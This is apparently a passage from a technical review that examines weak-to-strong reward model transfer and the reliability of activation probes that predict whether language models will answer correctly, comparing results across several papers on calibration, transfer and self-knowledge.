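ANCHOR was best or tied for best in 41 of 60 comparisons with the other three methods: 10 of 12 on source gain, 13 of 24 on target gain and 18 of 24 on net transfer. ANCHOR never did worse than its supervisor on the source, so its net transfer always equals its target gain, and the comparisons on those two measures largely count the same results twice. The target gain count also falls from 13 to 11 if it is calculated from the paper's full accuracy table, which differs from the main results in a few places.

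ANCHOR's most consistent advantage is therefore on familiar data. On the targets, it was on average 0.9 points more accurate than plain training, which can still matter in use. When reward models trained on HelpSteer3 had to pick the best of four responses from UltraFeedback, ANCHOR was right 48.9% of the time and the plain student 45.2%.

One of the 18 net transfer wins is a failure on the target. After training on HelpSteer3, the Qwen supervisor scored 59.43% on Anthropic Helpful and the ANCHOR student scored 56.82%, a target gain of −2.61. This counts as a net win for ANCHOR only because the other methods lost so much accuracy on the source. The plain student did better on the target, at 59.39%. A stronger penalty lowered ANCHOR's target accuracy to 54.31%, and anchoring the middle layers lowered it to 55.43%.

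Better weak labels would probably not have helped either, since the strong ceiling scored only 58.40% after training on HelpSteer3's own labels. Yet SEAM reached 67.63%, so Qwen could predict these preferences much better than the other results suggest. SEAM's score on Anthropic Helpful stayed between 67.6% and 68.0% whichever of the three helpfulness datasets Qwen trained on. SEAM's labels may have reflected the strong model's general concept of helpfulness more than the source annotators' preferences.

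To separate the effect of weak labels from that of changing datasets, the team compared each student with a strong model trained on the target dataset's own labels. For Llama on Anthropic Helpful, that model scored 72.64%, while the strong ceiling trained on HelpSteer3 scored 60.98%, so changing datasets lowered the score by 11.66 points. The plain student scored 54.42%, so weak labels lowered it by another 6.56 points.

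Changing datasets lowered scores by an average of 5.22 points across all 24 target tests. Using weak labels lowered them by a further 1.15 points with plain training, but only 0.23 with ANCHOR. Most of the shortfall would therefore remain even if weak-to-strong training worked perfectly.

Changing datasets lowered scores by an average of 8.4 points for helpfulness and 2.0 for harmlessness. On PKU-SafeRLHF, however, it raised them. A Llama model trained on RAIL's own labels scored 96.48% there, while one trained on PKU-SafeRLHF scored 89.28%. That dataset's training labels seem to predict its test labels surprisingly poorly.

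### Failure to generalise, or disagreement about what is helpful?

All these scores count a model as wrong when it disagrees with the target dataset's annotators. Suppose a student learnt HelpSteer3's standards perfectly, and HelpSteer3's annotators would agree with Anthropic's crowdworkers on 65% of pairs. The student would score 65% on Anthropic Helpful even though it had not failed to generalise.

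Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, largely let crowdworkers decide for themselves what "helpful" meant. They also asked for honest responses but expected little fact-checking, and the crowdworkers often preferred responses with broken web links. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, by contrast, gave their annotators detailed guidelines and encouraged them to check claims online. They had three to five people judge each pair of responses and discarded the pairs with the largest disagreements.

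Bai's team found that Anthropic's own researchers agreed with the crowdworkers on only about 63% of roughly 320 comparisons, though the team suspected that the sample was unrepresentative. A model that imitated those researchers perfectly would also score about 63% against the crowdworkers. The ceiling models trained on HelpSteer3 scored not much lower on Anthropic Helpful, at 60.98% and 58.40%.

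Some datasets' standards may conflict directly. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli et al., 2025) found that in Anthropic's data, expressing uncertainty or deflecting instead of answering directly made a response 14 percentage points less likely to be preferred. *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan et al., 2023) used GPT-4 to score honesty, which included expressing uncertainty when a model doesn't know. A reward model that learnt this standard from UltraFeedback and applied it correctly could lose accuracy on Anthropic Helpful. Movva and colleagues also found that the same feature, such as a joke, can help a response in one dataset and hurt it in another, but they did not compare HelpSteer3 with Anthropic Helpful.

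People also disagree within a dataset, and with themselves. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) identifies diverging preferences in about 39% of the pairs in the MultiPref dataset. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), the median annotator in the PRISM dataset gave conflicting scores on more than half of the pairs of similar prompts they had rated. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) reports signs that Anthropic's labels are noisier than some others, and that its paired responses are often very similar. Such noise helps explain why even models trained on Anthropic Helpful score only about 72% on it, but not why models trained on HelpSteer3 score more than 10 points lower, since both are tested on the same noisy labels.

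Reward models can also fail when nobody disputes the answer. Wang and colleagues tested their reward models on RM-Bench, where people had verified which response was correct. The model trained on HelpSteer3's English data chose the correct response 84.6% of the time when both responses were concise, but only 59.8% when the wrong one was longer. The accuracy of a model trained on the multilingual data fell only from 84.7% to 78.3%. The English model had learnt to rely on length, which disagreement between annotators can't explain.

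Both explanations are probably partly right, but Le's experiments can't show how much each contributes, because prompts, response styles and annotation rules all change together. Researchers could test this by having HelpSteer3's annotators relabel several hundred Anthropic Helpful pairs under their own guidelines. If a student trained on HelpSteer3 did well on the new labels and badly on the old ones, the drop would mostly reflect disagreement. A training penalty like ANCHOR's could not fix that, and the developer would have to decide whose preferences the model should follow. If the student did badly on both sets of labels, it would have failed to generalise.

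## Predicting from activations whether a model will answer correctly

Tests of correctness probes on new data are easier to interpret than tests of reward models, because trivia and arithmetic questions have answer keys, while preference datasets can disagree about which response is better. A probe trained on one set of factual questions usually ranks other factual questions better than chance, but its scores often stop being accurate probabilities on the new questions. The probe does much worse on mathematical word problems.

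### Asking a model how likely it is to be right

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, first tested the calibration of Anthropic models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. A model is well calibrated if, for example, 70% of the answers to which it gives a probability of 70% are right. The largest models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions with lettered options, and calibration improved with model size and with a few solved examples in the prompt. But replacing one option with "none of the above" made accuracy and calibration worse.

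For open questions, the team had the model write an answer, then asked it whether that answer was true or false and measured the probability it assigned to "true". Without examples in the prompt, these probabilities were poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%. They improved with 20 examples and, on short-answer tasks, when the model also saw five of its own attempts at the question. Answers with a probability above 50% were then much more likely to be right than answers in general, and this advantage grew with model size. For models of every size, answers from smaller models were the easiest to judge. This is discouraging for weak-to-strong supervision, which requires judging answers from the stronger model.

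The team also trained models to predict success from the question alone. They sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and used the share that were right as the training target. They trained the whole model rather than a probe on frozen activations, but later probe experiments followed the same approach. The table gives the 52-billion-parameter model's AUROC on each task.

| Test task | Trained on trivia only | Trained on the first four tasks |
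|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Arithmetic | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| Last word of a passage | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| Maths word problems (GSM8K) | 0.62 | 0.75 |

Training on trivia alone gave some ability to rank questions from every other task, and this ability generally increased with model size. Training on more varied tasks helped much more, even on the word problems, which were in neither training set.

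The probabilities transferred less well than the ranking. If a model gives 10% to every question it gets right and 5% to every question it gets wrong, its AUROC is a perfect 1, even though 10% is far too low for the questions it gets right. The Brier score penalises such errors. It is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, so lower is better. On arithmetic, the model trained on trivia had a Brier score of 0.194 despite its AUROC of 0.93. Including arithmetic in the training reduced the score to 0.042. Models trained only on trivia were mostly underconfident on new tasks, while the more varied training made the model overconfident on word problems.

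### A direction fitted on trivia

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues looked for similar information in frozen activations, applying their difference-of-averages probe at the end of the question. They tested six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. For each model, they chose a layer using 10,000 trivia questions, fitted the direction on almost 50,000 others, and applied it unchanged to five new datasets. For comparison, they asked each model to state its confidence as a percentage before answering.

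| Test dataset | Probe, six models | Stated confidence, six models | Probe, Llama 3.3 70B | Stated confidence, Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.73–0.83 | 0.50–0.64 | 0.83 | 0.58 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.68–0.83 | 0.50–0.64 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| Countries of cities | 0.73–0.88 | 0.50–0.76 | 0.88 | 0.69 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.78–0.86 | 0.50–0.91 | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.59–0.77 | 0.50–0.67 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
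| Maths word problems (GSM8K) | 0.50–0.60 | 0.50–0.60 | 0.50 | 0.60 |

On the four new datasets other than word problems, the probe had a higher AUROC than stated confidence in 23 of 24 comparisons. The exception was the largest model on arithmetic. For some of the smaller models, stated confidence was no better than chance, with an AUROC of almost exactly 0.5, so it was easy to beat.

The team also trained a classifier that saw only the text of the question. It did better than the probe on trivia for five of the six models, but worse in 23 of the 24 comparisons on the same four new datasets. This suggests that the activations contain a signal that transfers better than the question's wording, though it doesn't show whether that signal reflects a model's own knowledge or how hard the question is.

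Some models replied "I don't know" to certain questions, although the prompt asked for an answer in a fixed format. These questions had even lower probe scores than those the models answered wrongly. The direction may therefore represent something like confidence, which would explain why it also works on new subjects.

How well a probe transferred depended on its training data. Directions fitted on the narrower datasets were mostly at right angles to one another, and only some transferred well. The team suspects that some of these probes had learnt cues specific to their dataset. Such cues are less likely to work across a whole trivia training set, because trivia covers many subjects.

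The trivia direction worked well on arithmetic questions like "What is 5 plus 2?" but was close to guessing on maths word problems. Fitting a new direction and cut-off on word problems raised classification accuracy from about 50% to 65–67%, so the activations held some information about whether the model would answer correctly, but not along the trivia direction.

The choice of layer explains another part of the failure. For Llama 3.3 70B, layer 76 of 80 was best for trivia. Using layer 32 instead would have raised AUROC from 0.50 to 0.63 on word problems and from 0.84 to 0.98 on arithmetic. But finding that layer requires correct answers from the new dataset.

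The cut-off also transferred badly. With the direction and cut-off from trivia, accuracy for Llama 3.3 70B on arithmetic was only 52%, despite the AUROC of 0.84. A probe fitted on arithmetic reached 94%. Kadavath's probabilities had the same problem. Someone using such a probe on a new subject would need at least a small labelled sample from that subject to set the cut-off. This is easy where answers exist, since 160 trivia questions were enough to find a reasonable direction and about 2,560 worked as well as the full training set. For questions that nobody can answer, even 160 labels may be impossible to get.

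### How much model size matters

Moreno Cencerrado's team describes the signal as strongest and most consistent in Llama 3.3 70B, their largest model. Llama had the highest AUROC on trivia and Olympic medals, but the second lowest on birth years, and on cities it only tied with a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. With only one model of Llama's size, it is hard to separate the effect of size from other differences between the models.

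In *Factual Self-Awareness in Language Models*, Tamoyan, Dutta and Gurevych (2025) make a cleaner comparison using four Pythia models, which share their training data and general design. They wrote sentence templates for facts about football players, films, cities and songs, such as "The director of the movie Inception is". Their linear probes read the activations at the end of the template, just before the answer.

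They checked how highly the model ranked each token of the right answer among all the tokens it could have produced, rather than marking its written answers. A token counted as known if it was in the top 500, and as forgotten if it was in the bottom 30% of the vocabulary. A fact was "known" if it had more known tokens than forgotten ones, and "forgotten" if it had fewer. For instance, a fact whose answer is "Christopher Nolan" would be known if "Christopher" ranked 40th and "Nolan" ranked 3rd.

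This avoids having to match differently worded answers, but a model can still get a "known" fact wrong, because it would almost never produce a token that it ranks 400th. Facts whose tokens all rank in the middle get neither label, which leaves out many of the cases that would be hardest to classify. The AUROC values below are therefore not comparable with those from Moreno Cencerrado's experiment.

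| Model | Share of facts in the larger class | Probe accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 82% | 82% | 0.55 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 80% | 83% | 0.84 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 75% | 83% | 0.86 |
| Pythia 12B | 67% | 79% | 0.85 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 51% | 82% | 0.90 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 56% | 83% | 0.90 |

For the smallest model, the probe did no better than always choosing the larger class. AUROC was much higher at 1.4 billion parameters and stayed about the same in larger models. The differences among the three larger Pythia models are well within the reported standard deviations.

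Tamoyan and colleagues also report that the probe's advantage over always choosing the larger class grows steadily with model size, from 0 to 12 percentage points. But most of this growth comes from the larger class shrinking from 82% to 67% of examples, which leaves more room for an advantage. The probe's accuracy was lowest for the 12-billion-parameter model, so AUROC is the better measure.

The probe on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma did better than the one on the 12-billion-parameter Pythia, so size is not the only factor, although the comparison is rough because each model had its own set of known and forgotten facts. During the training of Pythia 1.4B, the signal appeared early and soon levelled off. These tests used the same four kinds of fact as the probe's training data. Kadavath's team found that larger models did better on unfamiliar tasks, so size may matter more for transfer than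 for reading the signal on familiar questions.

### Changes to the wording and context

The same team tested how well the Gemma 2 2B probe worked when the prompt changed. Its AUROC was 0.90 with the original template and fell only to 0.88 when the film or song title was in quotation marks. It was 0.87 when the prompt started with an irrelevant sentence about a cat, 0.86 when the question came before the template, and 0.85 when the prompt included facts about other entities.

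The largest drop, to 0.77, came from adding other facts about the same entity, such as stating the release year of *Inception* before its director. Accuracy fell from 82% to 65%. The change is realistic because conversations often stay on one subject. The drop may have occurred because the extra facts change what the model can recall, so labels from the plain prompt could be wrong. Relabelling each fact in its new context would show whether the probe had failed or the model's knowledge had changed.

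### Transfer within a subject and across subjects

In *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested transfer over a wider range of subjects. They sampled 100 answers to each question and used linear probes to predict the share that would be correct, again from the question alone. They used three models and seven datasets covering factual knowledge, mathematics and general exams. The table shows Brier scores for Olmo 3 7B on two factual datasets, TriviaQA and the much harder SimpleQA, and two mathematical ones, GSM8K and the harder MATH.

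| Probe trained on | TriviaQA | SimpleQA | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.110 | 0.040 | 0.138 | 0.155 |
| SimpleQA | 0.334 | 0.013 | 0.534 | 0.451 |
| GSM8K | 0.292 | 0.604 | 0.036 | 0.050 |
| MATH | 0.263 | 0.481 | 0.038 | 0.037 |
| Random probabilities | 0.275 | 0.313 | 0.312 | 0.294 |

Probes transferred well between the two mathematical datasets but poorly between mathematics and factual questions. Yang and colleagues conclude that probes transfer reasonably well within a subject and unreliably across subjects. This is fair for mathematics, but the factual results are worse than they look.

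For all three models, a probe trained on SimpleQA did worse on TriviaQA than random probabilities. Olmo gets only 2% of SimpleQA right but 49% of TriviaQA, so a probe trained on SimpleQA probably learns to give low probabilities to almost every question. The TriviaQA probe's score of 0.040 on SimpleQA is less impressive than it looks, because predicting 2% for every question would have scored no more than about 0.02, where lower is better. Choosing 2% requires knowing how hard SimpleQA is, which the probe failed to detect.

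Differences in difficulty may also explain some of the failures across subjects. gpt-oss-20b gets 96% of GSM8K right and 4% of SimpleQA. A probe trained on its GSM8K results had a very poor score of 0.863 on SimpleQA, as would be expected if it predicted near-certain success on questions that the model almost always gets wrong. Yet a probe trained on its TriviaQA results scored 0.027 on GSM8K, slightly better than the probe trained on GSM8K itself. Researchers could separate the effects of subject and difficulty by comparing datasets from different subjects on which the model is equally accurate.

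For Olmo, a probe trained on TriviaQA and GSM8K together was nearly as good on each as the specialised probes. The combined training did not reliably help on general exams. Varied training data therefore helps, as it did in 2022, but someone has to anticipate which subjects to include.

Asking the model for its confidence was also a stronger alternative to the probe here than in Moreno Cencerrado's experiment. For gpt-oss-20b, stated confidence had a better Brier score than the probe on five of the seven datasets, without using any labels. For Qwen3 8B, stated confidence scored worse than random probabilities on three datasets. The case for using a probe instead of asking therefore depends on the model, and it may weaken as models get better at stating their confidence.

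### Removing shortcuts from the training labels

A probe can also fail to transfer because it learnt a shortcut. If a model's correct trivia answers tend to be short, a probe that reads activations after the answer may learn to detect short answers. In *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, Bhandari, Harshith and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent this by changing the labels. Their probes check answers the model has already written, so they can detect an error but can't save the compute used to write the answer.

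The team added the word "True" or "False" after each answer and trained the probe to predict whether that word was accurate. "True" after a correct answer and "False" after a wrong one counted as agreement, and the other two combinations counted as disagreement. All four combinations were equally common in training, so neither the answer's length nor the added word could predict the label by itself.

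They trained the probes on TriviaQA and tested them on two other sets of factual questions, HaluEval and PopQA. PopQA's questions are about more obscure entities. The linear probe in the table is linear discriminant analysis, which starts from the difference between the classes' average activations and gives less weight to directions in which they vary for other reasons. The non-linear probe is a small neural network. The last column gives results for the same kind of network trained on ordinary right-or-wrong labels at the end of the answer. All values are AUROC.

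| Model and test dataset | Linear, new labels | Non-linear, new labels | Non-linear, ordinary labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, TriviaQA | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Gemma 2 2B, HaluEval | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| Gemma 2 2B, PopQA | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, TriviaQA | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, HaluEval | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, PopQA | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, TriviaQA | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
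| Qwen2.5 3B, HaluEval | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, PopQA | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.59 |

For Gemma and Llama, ordinary labels gave the best results on TriviaQA but not on the new datasets, as one would expect if ordinary labels let a probe learn shortcuts. Overall, the new labels did better in five of the six tests on new data. But the two kinds of probe also read different tokens, so the labels may not account for the whole difference. Training an ordinary probe at the added word would separate the two effects.

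The non-linear probes may also rely on the shortcuts. Suppose 80% of short answers are correct and 80% of long answers are wrong. A probe that predicted agreement whenever a short answer came before "True" or a long one before "False" would be right 80% of the time. Balancing the four combinations doesn't prevent this, because the rule uses length and the added word together. A neural network can easily combine two features, whereas a linear probe can do so only if the model's activations have already combined them. Bhandari and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't ruled this out.

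The linear results are therefore the cleaner evidence. They are lower, but they still beat the non-linear probes with ordinary labels in five of the six tests on new data, so the new labels probably help. The advantage of non-linear probes is less certain. Yang's team found that small neural networks did no better than linear probes when predicting success from the question, but their task didn't require the probe to combine an answer with an added word. They also used larger models, where Bhandari's team notes that truth may be easier to read linearly.

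Another experiment with Gemma shows how testing on similar data can mislead. The team kept only the 64 main directions of variation in the activations and retrained the non-linear probe. The retrained probe kept 95% of the original's above-chance performance on HaluEval, which alone would suggest that almost nothing was lost, but only 56% on PopQA.

### Detecting an error without predicting failure

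A monitor for multi-step work might treat mistakes in the steps so far as a warning that the final answer will be wrong. Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) tested whether that warning is informative in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*. They wrote 500 arithmetic problems with two to four steps, laid out as conversations, and replaced an earlier answer with a wrong one (for example, off by one, ten times too large or in the wrong unit). They trained linear probes on Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 8 billion parameters to distinguish conversations containing an error from those without.

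The probes did this almost perfectly, with AUROCs of 0.985 to 0.997. Holding out whole problems from training hardly changed the result. When the team left one of the five types of error out of training, the probes still detected it with an AUROC above 0.91, so they had not just learnt what each type looked like.

To test failure prediction, the team took only the problems with an error and checked whether the same probe scores were higher when the error had turned a right final answer into a wrong one. The AUROC was between 0.47 and 0.53, which is no better than guessing. The models' stated confidence didn't predict failure either. It was almost always very high or very low, and the error rates were indistinguishable between the two.

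The contrast is not very surprising, because every problem in the second test contained an error. A perfect error detector could give them all the same high score, and its AUROC for failure would then be 0.5. Goel and colleagues showed that detecting an error is a poor way to predict its consequences, but they did not train a probe to predict failure. The activations may still contain that information, and a probe trained on the final outcomes would test this directly.

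The failure test was also small. Each model had 258 conversations across three conditions, which implies 86 problems per condition. The models got at most 31% of these right without an added error, so fewer than 30 problems per model could go from right to wrong. With so few cases, the margin of error on the AUROC is at least ±0.13, and the experiment could easily have missed a weak signal.

The team then tried using the probe to trigger a correction. On 65 problems with Qwen2.5 3B, telling the model to recheck its work changed no outcomes. Having the model redo the previous step fixed 21 wrong answers but broke 16 right ones. Sampling four continuations and keeping the one with the least error-like activations fixed four answers and broke one, but used roughly ten times the usual compute. Redoing the step removed much of what the probe was detecting. Across the models tested, the share of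 problems with an error that set off the probe fell from 96–100% to 32–39%, but the final answers were no more accurate.

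## Whether correctness probes read self-knowledge or question difficulty

Some questions are hard for almost every model, so a probe can predict whether a model will answer correctly from the question's difficulty, without reading anything the model represents about itself. For example, if Llama's activations show that a question is about an obscure footballer, a probe can learn that Llama usually gets such questions wrong. Qwen probably gets them wrong too, and a probe on Qwen's activations would have made the same prediction. Moreno Cencerrado's probe did better on new datasets than a classifier that saw only the question's text, but this could just be because a question's difficulty is easier to predict from activations than from its wording.

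### Predicting one model from another model's activations

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) directly compared the two explanations in *Masked by Consensus*. They treated activations as a mixture of public information, which any model could compute from the question, and private information about the model's own state, such as whether it has retrieved the relevant fact. Only private information would count as self-knowledge.

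They used Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, with three datasets of factual questions (Mintaka, TriviaQA and HotpotQA) and two of mathematical problems (MATH and GSM1K). To predict which questions Gemma would get right, for example, they fitted linear probes to Gemma's activations at the end of each question. They then fitted similar probes to Llama's and Qwen's activations for the same questions, still using Gemma's results as the labels. A fourth set of activations came from an embedding model, which turns text into numbers for uses such as search and doesn't answer questions. The comparison, averaged over every fifth layer, is

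own-model advantage = AUROC with the model's own activations − best AUROC with another model's activations

On the full test sets, Gemma's own activations had an advantage of about 0.02 on each factual dataset. For Llama and Qwen, the figure ranged from −0.012 to 0.002, and in mathematics no model had an advantage. Even Gemma's result is weak evidence of self-knowledge, because its activations were also usually the best for predicting the other models' results, which may mean that Gemma represents the questions better.

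### Why agreement between models hides the difference

On average, two of these models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematical ones. A probe that detects whether one model will succeed is therefore usually right about the others. In this invented example, the aim is to predict model A's results.

| Question | Model A | Model B | Prediction from A's activations | Prediction from B's activations |
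|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right | Right | Right | Right |
| 2 | Right | Right | Right | Right |
| 3 | Right | Right | Right | Right |
| 4 | Right | Right | Wrong | Right |
| 5 | Right | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
| 6 | Wrong | Right | Wrong | Right |
| 7 | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| 8 | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| 9 | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| 10 | Wrong | Wrong | Right | Wrong |

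The probe on B's activations detects only whether B will succeed. The probe on A's activations detects something specific to A, but it makes mistakes on questions 4 and 10. Each probe correctly predicts eight of A's ten results, so an ordinary accuracy test shows no difference between them. On questions 5 and 6, where the two models' results differ, only the probe on A's activations predicts A's results correctly.

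Ashuach and colleagues therefore tested their probes only on disagreements, of which there were between 142 and 2,967 for each dataset and pair of models. They still trained the probes on all the questions. B's result on a disagreement is always the opposite of A's, so a probe trained only on disagreements could seem to detect a lot about A by detecting when B will succeed and predicting the opposite.

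### A small advantage on facts and none in mathematics

On the factual disagreements, each model's own activations gave the best predictions in all nine combinations of model and dataset, and every advantage was statistically significant. Small neural networks gave the same pattern as linear probes. The paper puts the advantage at about 5%, but this is a share of the distance to a perfect score:

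share = (own AUROC − best other AUROC) / (1 − best other AUROC)

On TriviaQA, Gemma's own probe beat the best other probe by 0.034 AUROC, or 6.8%, which implies that they scored about 0.53 and 0.50 respectively. Across the nine combinations, the difference in AUROC was only 0.015 to 0.034.

Gemma's own probe scored about 0.75 on the full TriviaQA test set, so it did much worse on the disagreements. Some of that drop would probably occur even with good self-knowledge, because chance can partly decide whether a model gets a borderline question right. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) stored Llama 3.1 8B's weights at lower precision and retested it on MMLU, a set of exam questions. Its accuracy changed by less than a percentage point, but 20% of its answers switched between right and wrong. Two different models disagreed about as often in Ashuach's factual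 tests.

Testing only on questions where two models' results differ also puts the other model's activations at a disadvantage. On most questions, signs that Llama will succeed also predict that Gemma will, so a probe trained on Llama's activations to predict Gemma's results learns to use them. On the test questions, those signs predict the wrong result. The advantage of a model's own activations still suggests that they contain something specific to that model, but its size may overstate how much they add. The embedding model doesn't have this disadvantage, because it has no results of its own, and it also did worse than the models' own activations. A further check would be to predict Gemma's results from Qwen's activations on questions where Gemma and Llama disagree, since that selection doesn't depend on Qwen's results.

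In mathematics, own-model activations had no consistent advantage even on disagreements. The differences ranged from −0.011 to −0.004 on MATH and from −0.060 to 0.012 on GSM1K, where each pair of models disagreed on only about 140 to 220 questions. For Llama on MATH, the published figures imply AUROCs of around 0.4 for both probes, so on disagreements they tended to score Llama's wrong answers above its right ones. A probe that detects difficulty could do this if the disagreements Llama got wrong were on easier questions than those it got right.

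The results across layers also fit this division between facts and mathematics. On factual questions, the advantage of a model's own activations was close to zero in the early layers, became reliably positive from about layer 10 to 15, and grew in later ones. Ashuach and colleagues suggest that the probe is detecting memory retrieval, which builds up as the model processes the question and differs between models. They found no such trend for MATH, and on GSM1K another model's activations did better at most depths. The difficulty of a mathematical problem may depend more on its structure, which every model can represent.

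Adding Qwen3 32B as a source of activations made the comparison harder for the three smaller models. Seven of their nine advantages on factual questions remained significant, and the two that didn't were both on Mintaka. Qwen3 32B's own activations had an advantage of 0.022 on TriviaQA and 0.015 on HotpotQA, but none on Mintaka or in mathematics. The private signal is still present in a model of this size, but one larger model isn't enough to tell whether it grows or shrinks with scale.

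The team also checked how much a probe could predict from a question's subject alone. They replaced each question with a sentence that only listed its names and nouns, then fitted probes to the model's activations for that sentence. These probes kept 54% of the original probes' above-chance performance on Mintaka and about 75% on TriviaQA, HotpotQA and MATH. On GSM1K they did no better than guessing, since nouns such as "savings account" reveal little about how hard a calculation is. Much of the signal on factual questions therefore comes from which people and things a question mentions. Some of that signal could still be private to the model, because models differ in which subjects they know well.

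### One predictor for many models

Xiao and colleagues conclude that models have little special access to their own correctness. They fine-tuned whole language models, rather than fitting probes, to read a question and predict whether a given model would answer it correctly. Llama 3.1 8B predicted its own results on MMLU with 69.4% accuracy, and Qwen2.5 7B predicted Llama's with 69.0%. By AUROC, Llama predicted both its own correctness and Qwen's slightly better than Qwen did. When the predictors could also see the answers, Qwen was more accurate at predicting both models. Xiao's team attributes this to Qwen's greater knowledge of the subjects in MMLU.

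They then trained one predictor, based on Qwen3 8B, on the questions, answers and results of eight models. Its average AUROC was 0.866, compared with 0.825 for eight predictors each trained on one model's results. It also predicted Qwen3 8B's results better than a copy of Qwen3 8B trained only on those results (0.867 against 0.835). The shared predictor had eight times as many examples, so this doesn't rule out self-knowledge, but any self-knowledge helped less than the extra data on other models' successes and failures.

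These results are compatible with Ashuach's. Xiao's team reports results for the full set of questions, but not separately for questions where the models disagree. Ashuach's team also found almost no own-model advantage on the full set. Some research on shared errors suggests that more capable models make more similar mistakes. If so, tests on the full set will become even worse at revealing self-knowledge as models improve.

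### Wrong answers that a model recalls with confidence

In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue that a model's activations mainly show whether it is recalling something, which may be wrong. Private information about a model's memory therefore may not show whether its answer is true. For example, models are trained on a lot of text that links Barack Obama with Chicago. That association can lead a model to say correctly that he studied there and incorrectly that he was born there.

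The team gave Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B 12,293 factual sentences to complete. To sort the errors, they blocked the flow of information from the subject's name to the rest of the sentence and measured how much the model's prediction changed. If the change was larger than the average for correct answers, they classed the error as driven by an association with the subject. Llama made 1,406 errors of this kind and 7,381 others.

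Separate probes then had to distinguish each kind of error from correct answers. The table gives AUROC for Llama.

| Method | Errors driven by an association | Other errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the subject's name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Probe on the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Wikipedia page views of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 |

The probes for association-driven errors were trained on errors of that kind, so unfamiliar data doesn't explain their poor results. The subject's page views, which are public and require no access to the model, were almost as good as the probes at detecting the other errors. Some of the overlap between association-driven errors and correct answers follows from how the team sorted them, since both rely heavily on the subject's name. But they were also alike in ways the sorting didn't use, such as how strongly the early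 layers represented the subject.

Association-driven errors were also more common for popular subjects, which people are likely to ask about. They made up 14% of all responses for the most popular subjects and 1% for the least popular. Other errors made up 34% of responses for the most popular subjects, so almost three in ten errors on those subjects were of the kind that probes find hard to detect. A probe that performs well on obscure trivia could do much worse on the subjects people usually ask about.

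*Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (Lu, 2026) found a related problem in probes applied after the model has written its answer. Lu sampled answers to questions about mathematics and films from four models with up to 14 billion parameters, then asked each model whether its answers were correct. Lu fitted a direction to the difference between right and wrong answers in one subject and tested it in the other, on right answers that the model had confidently rejected and wrong answers that it had confidently endorsed. In all eight tests, the direction tended to score the endorsed wrong answers above the rejected right ones.

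These probes seem to read the model's own verdict on its answer, which doesn't help catch a wrong answer that the model confidently judges correct. The cases don't show how often the conflict occurs in ordinary use, because Lu kept only questions that a model sometimes got right and sometimes wrong, and on which it gave confident verdicts.

### Reordering the answer options

Reordering a question's answer options shouldn't change what a model knows, and should make little difference to how hard the question is. In *Do We Know What LLMs Don't Know?*, Zhao, Köksal and colleagues (2025) tested whether six methods for deciding if a model knows an answer gave the same result after such changes. Only one of the six is a classifier on activations. The others use the probability of the answer, ask the model a further question or give it a further option.

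The team measured the overlap between verdicts before and after a change. For questions that the method judged the model to know, this is the number accepted both times divided by the number accepted at least once. They calculated the same ratio for rejected questions and combined the two with a harmonic mean, which stays low if either is low. When they shuffled the options for Mistral 7B and used the answer's probability, the overlaps were 0.72 and 0.28:

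2 × 0.72 × 0.28 / (0.72 + 0.28) = 0.40

This is the source of the paper's figure of around 40% agreement, which understates the method's consistency, since it gave the same verdict on 75% of the questions. The activation classifier's overlap was 0.60 for Mistral, 0.66 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.36 for OLMo 2 7B, and its verdict stayed the same on 81%, 86% and 61% of questions, respectively. Some of the changed verdicts may have been correct, because Mistral often changed its answer when the options changed position.

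Different methods sometimes disagreed almost completely. On HellaSwag, a set of commonsense questions, two methods applied to Mistral gave the same verdict on as few as 7% of questions. One was the activation classifier, and the other asked the model whether it needed more information. Two methods that each accepted half the questions at random would agree on about 50%. The much lower agreement means that one method accepted most of what the other rejected, which suggests that the cut-offs were badly placed. For a method that asks the model for its confidence, replacing extreme cut-offs with 0.5 raised the overlap after shuffling from 0.05 to 0.48.

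Average scores can hide this instability. On MMLU with Mistral, the activation classifier scored 0.64 at identifying questions the model would get wrong. After small changes to the prompts, such as typos and reordered options, it scored 0.68, but the overlap between its verdicts before and after the changes was only about 0.6. The methods weren't reliably more consistent on larger models. A robustness test therefore needs to check whether a probe flags the same questions after such changes, as well as whether its average score stays stable.

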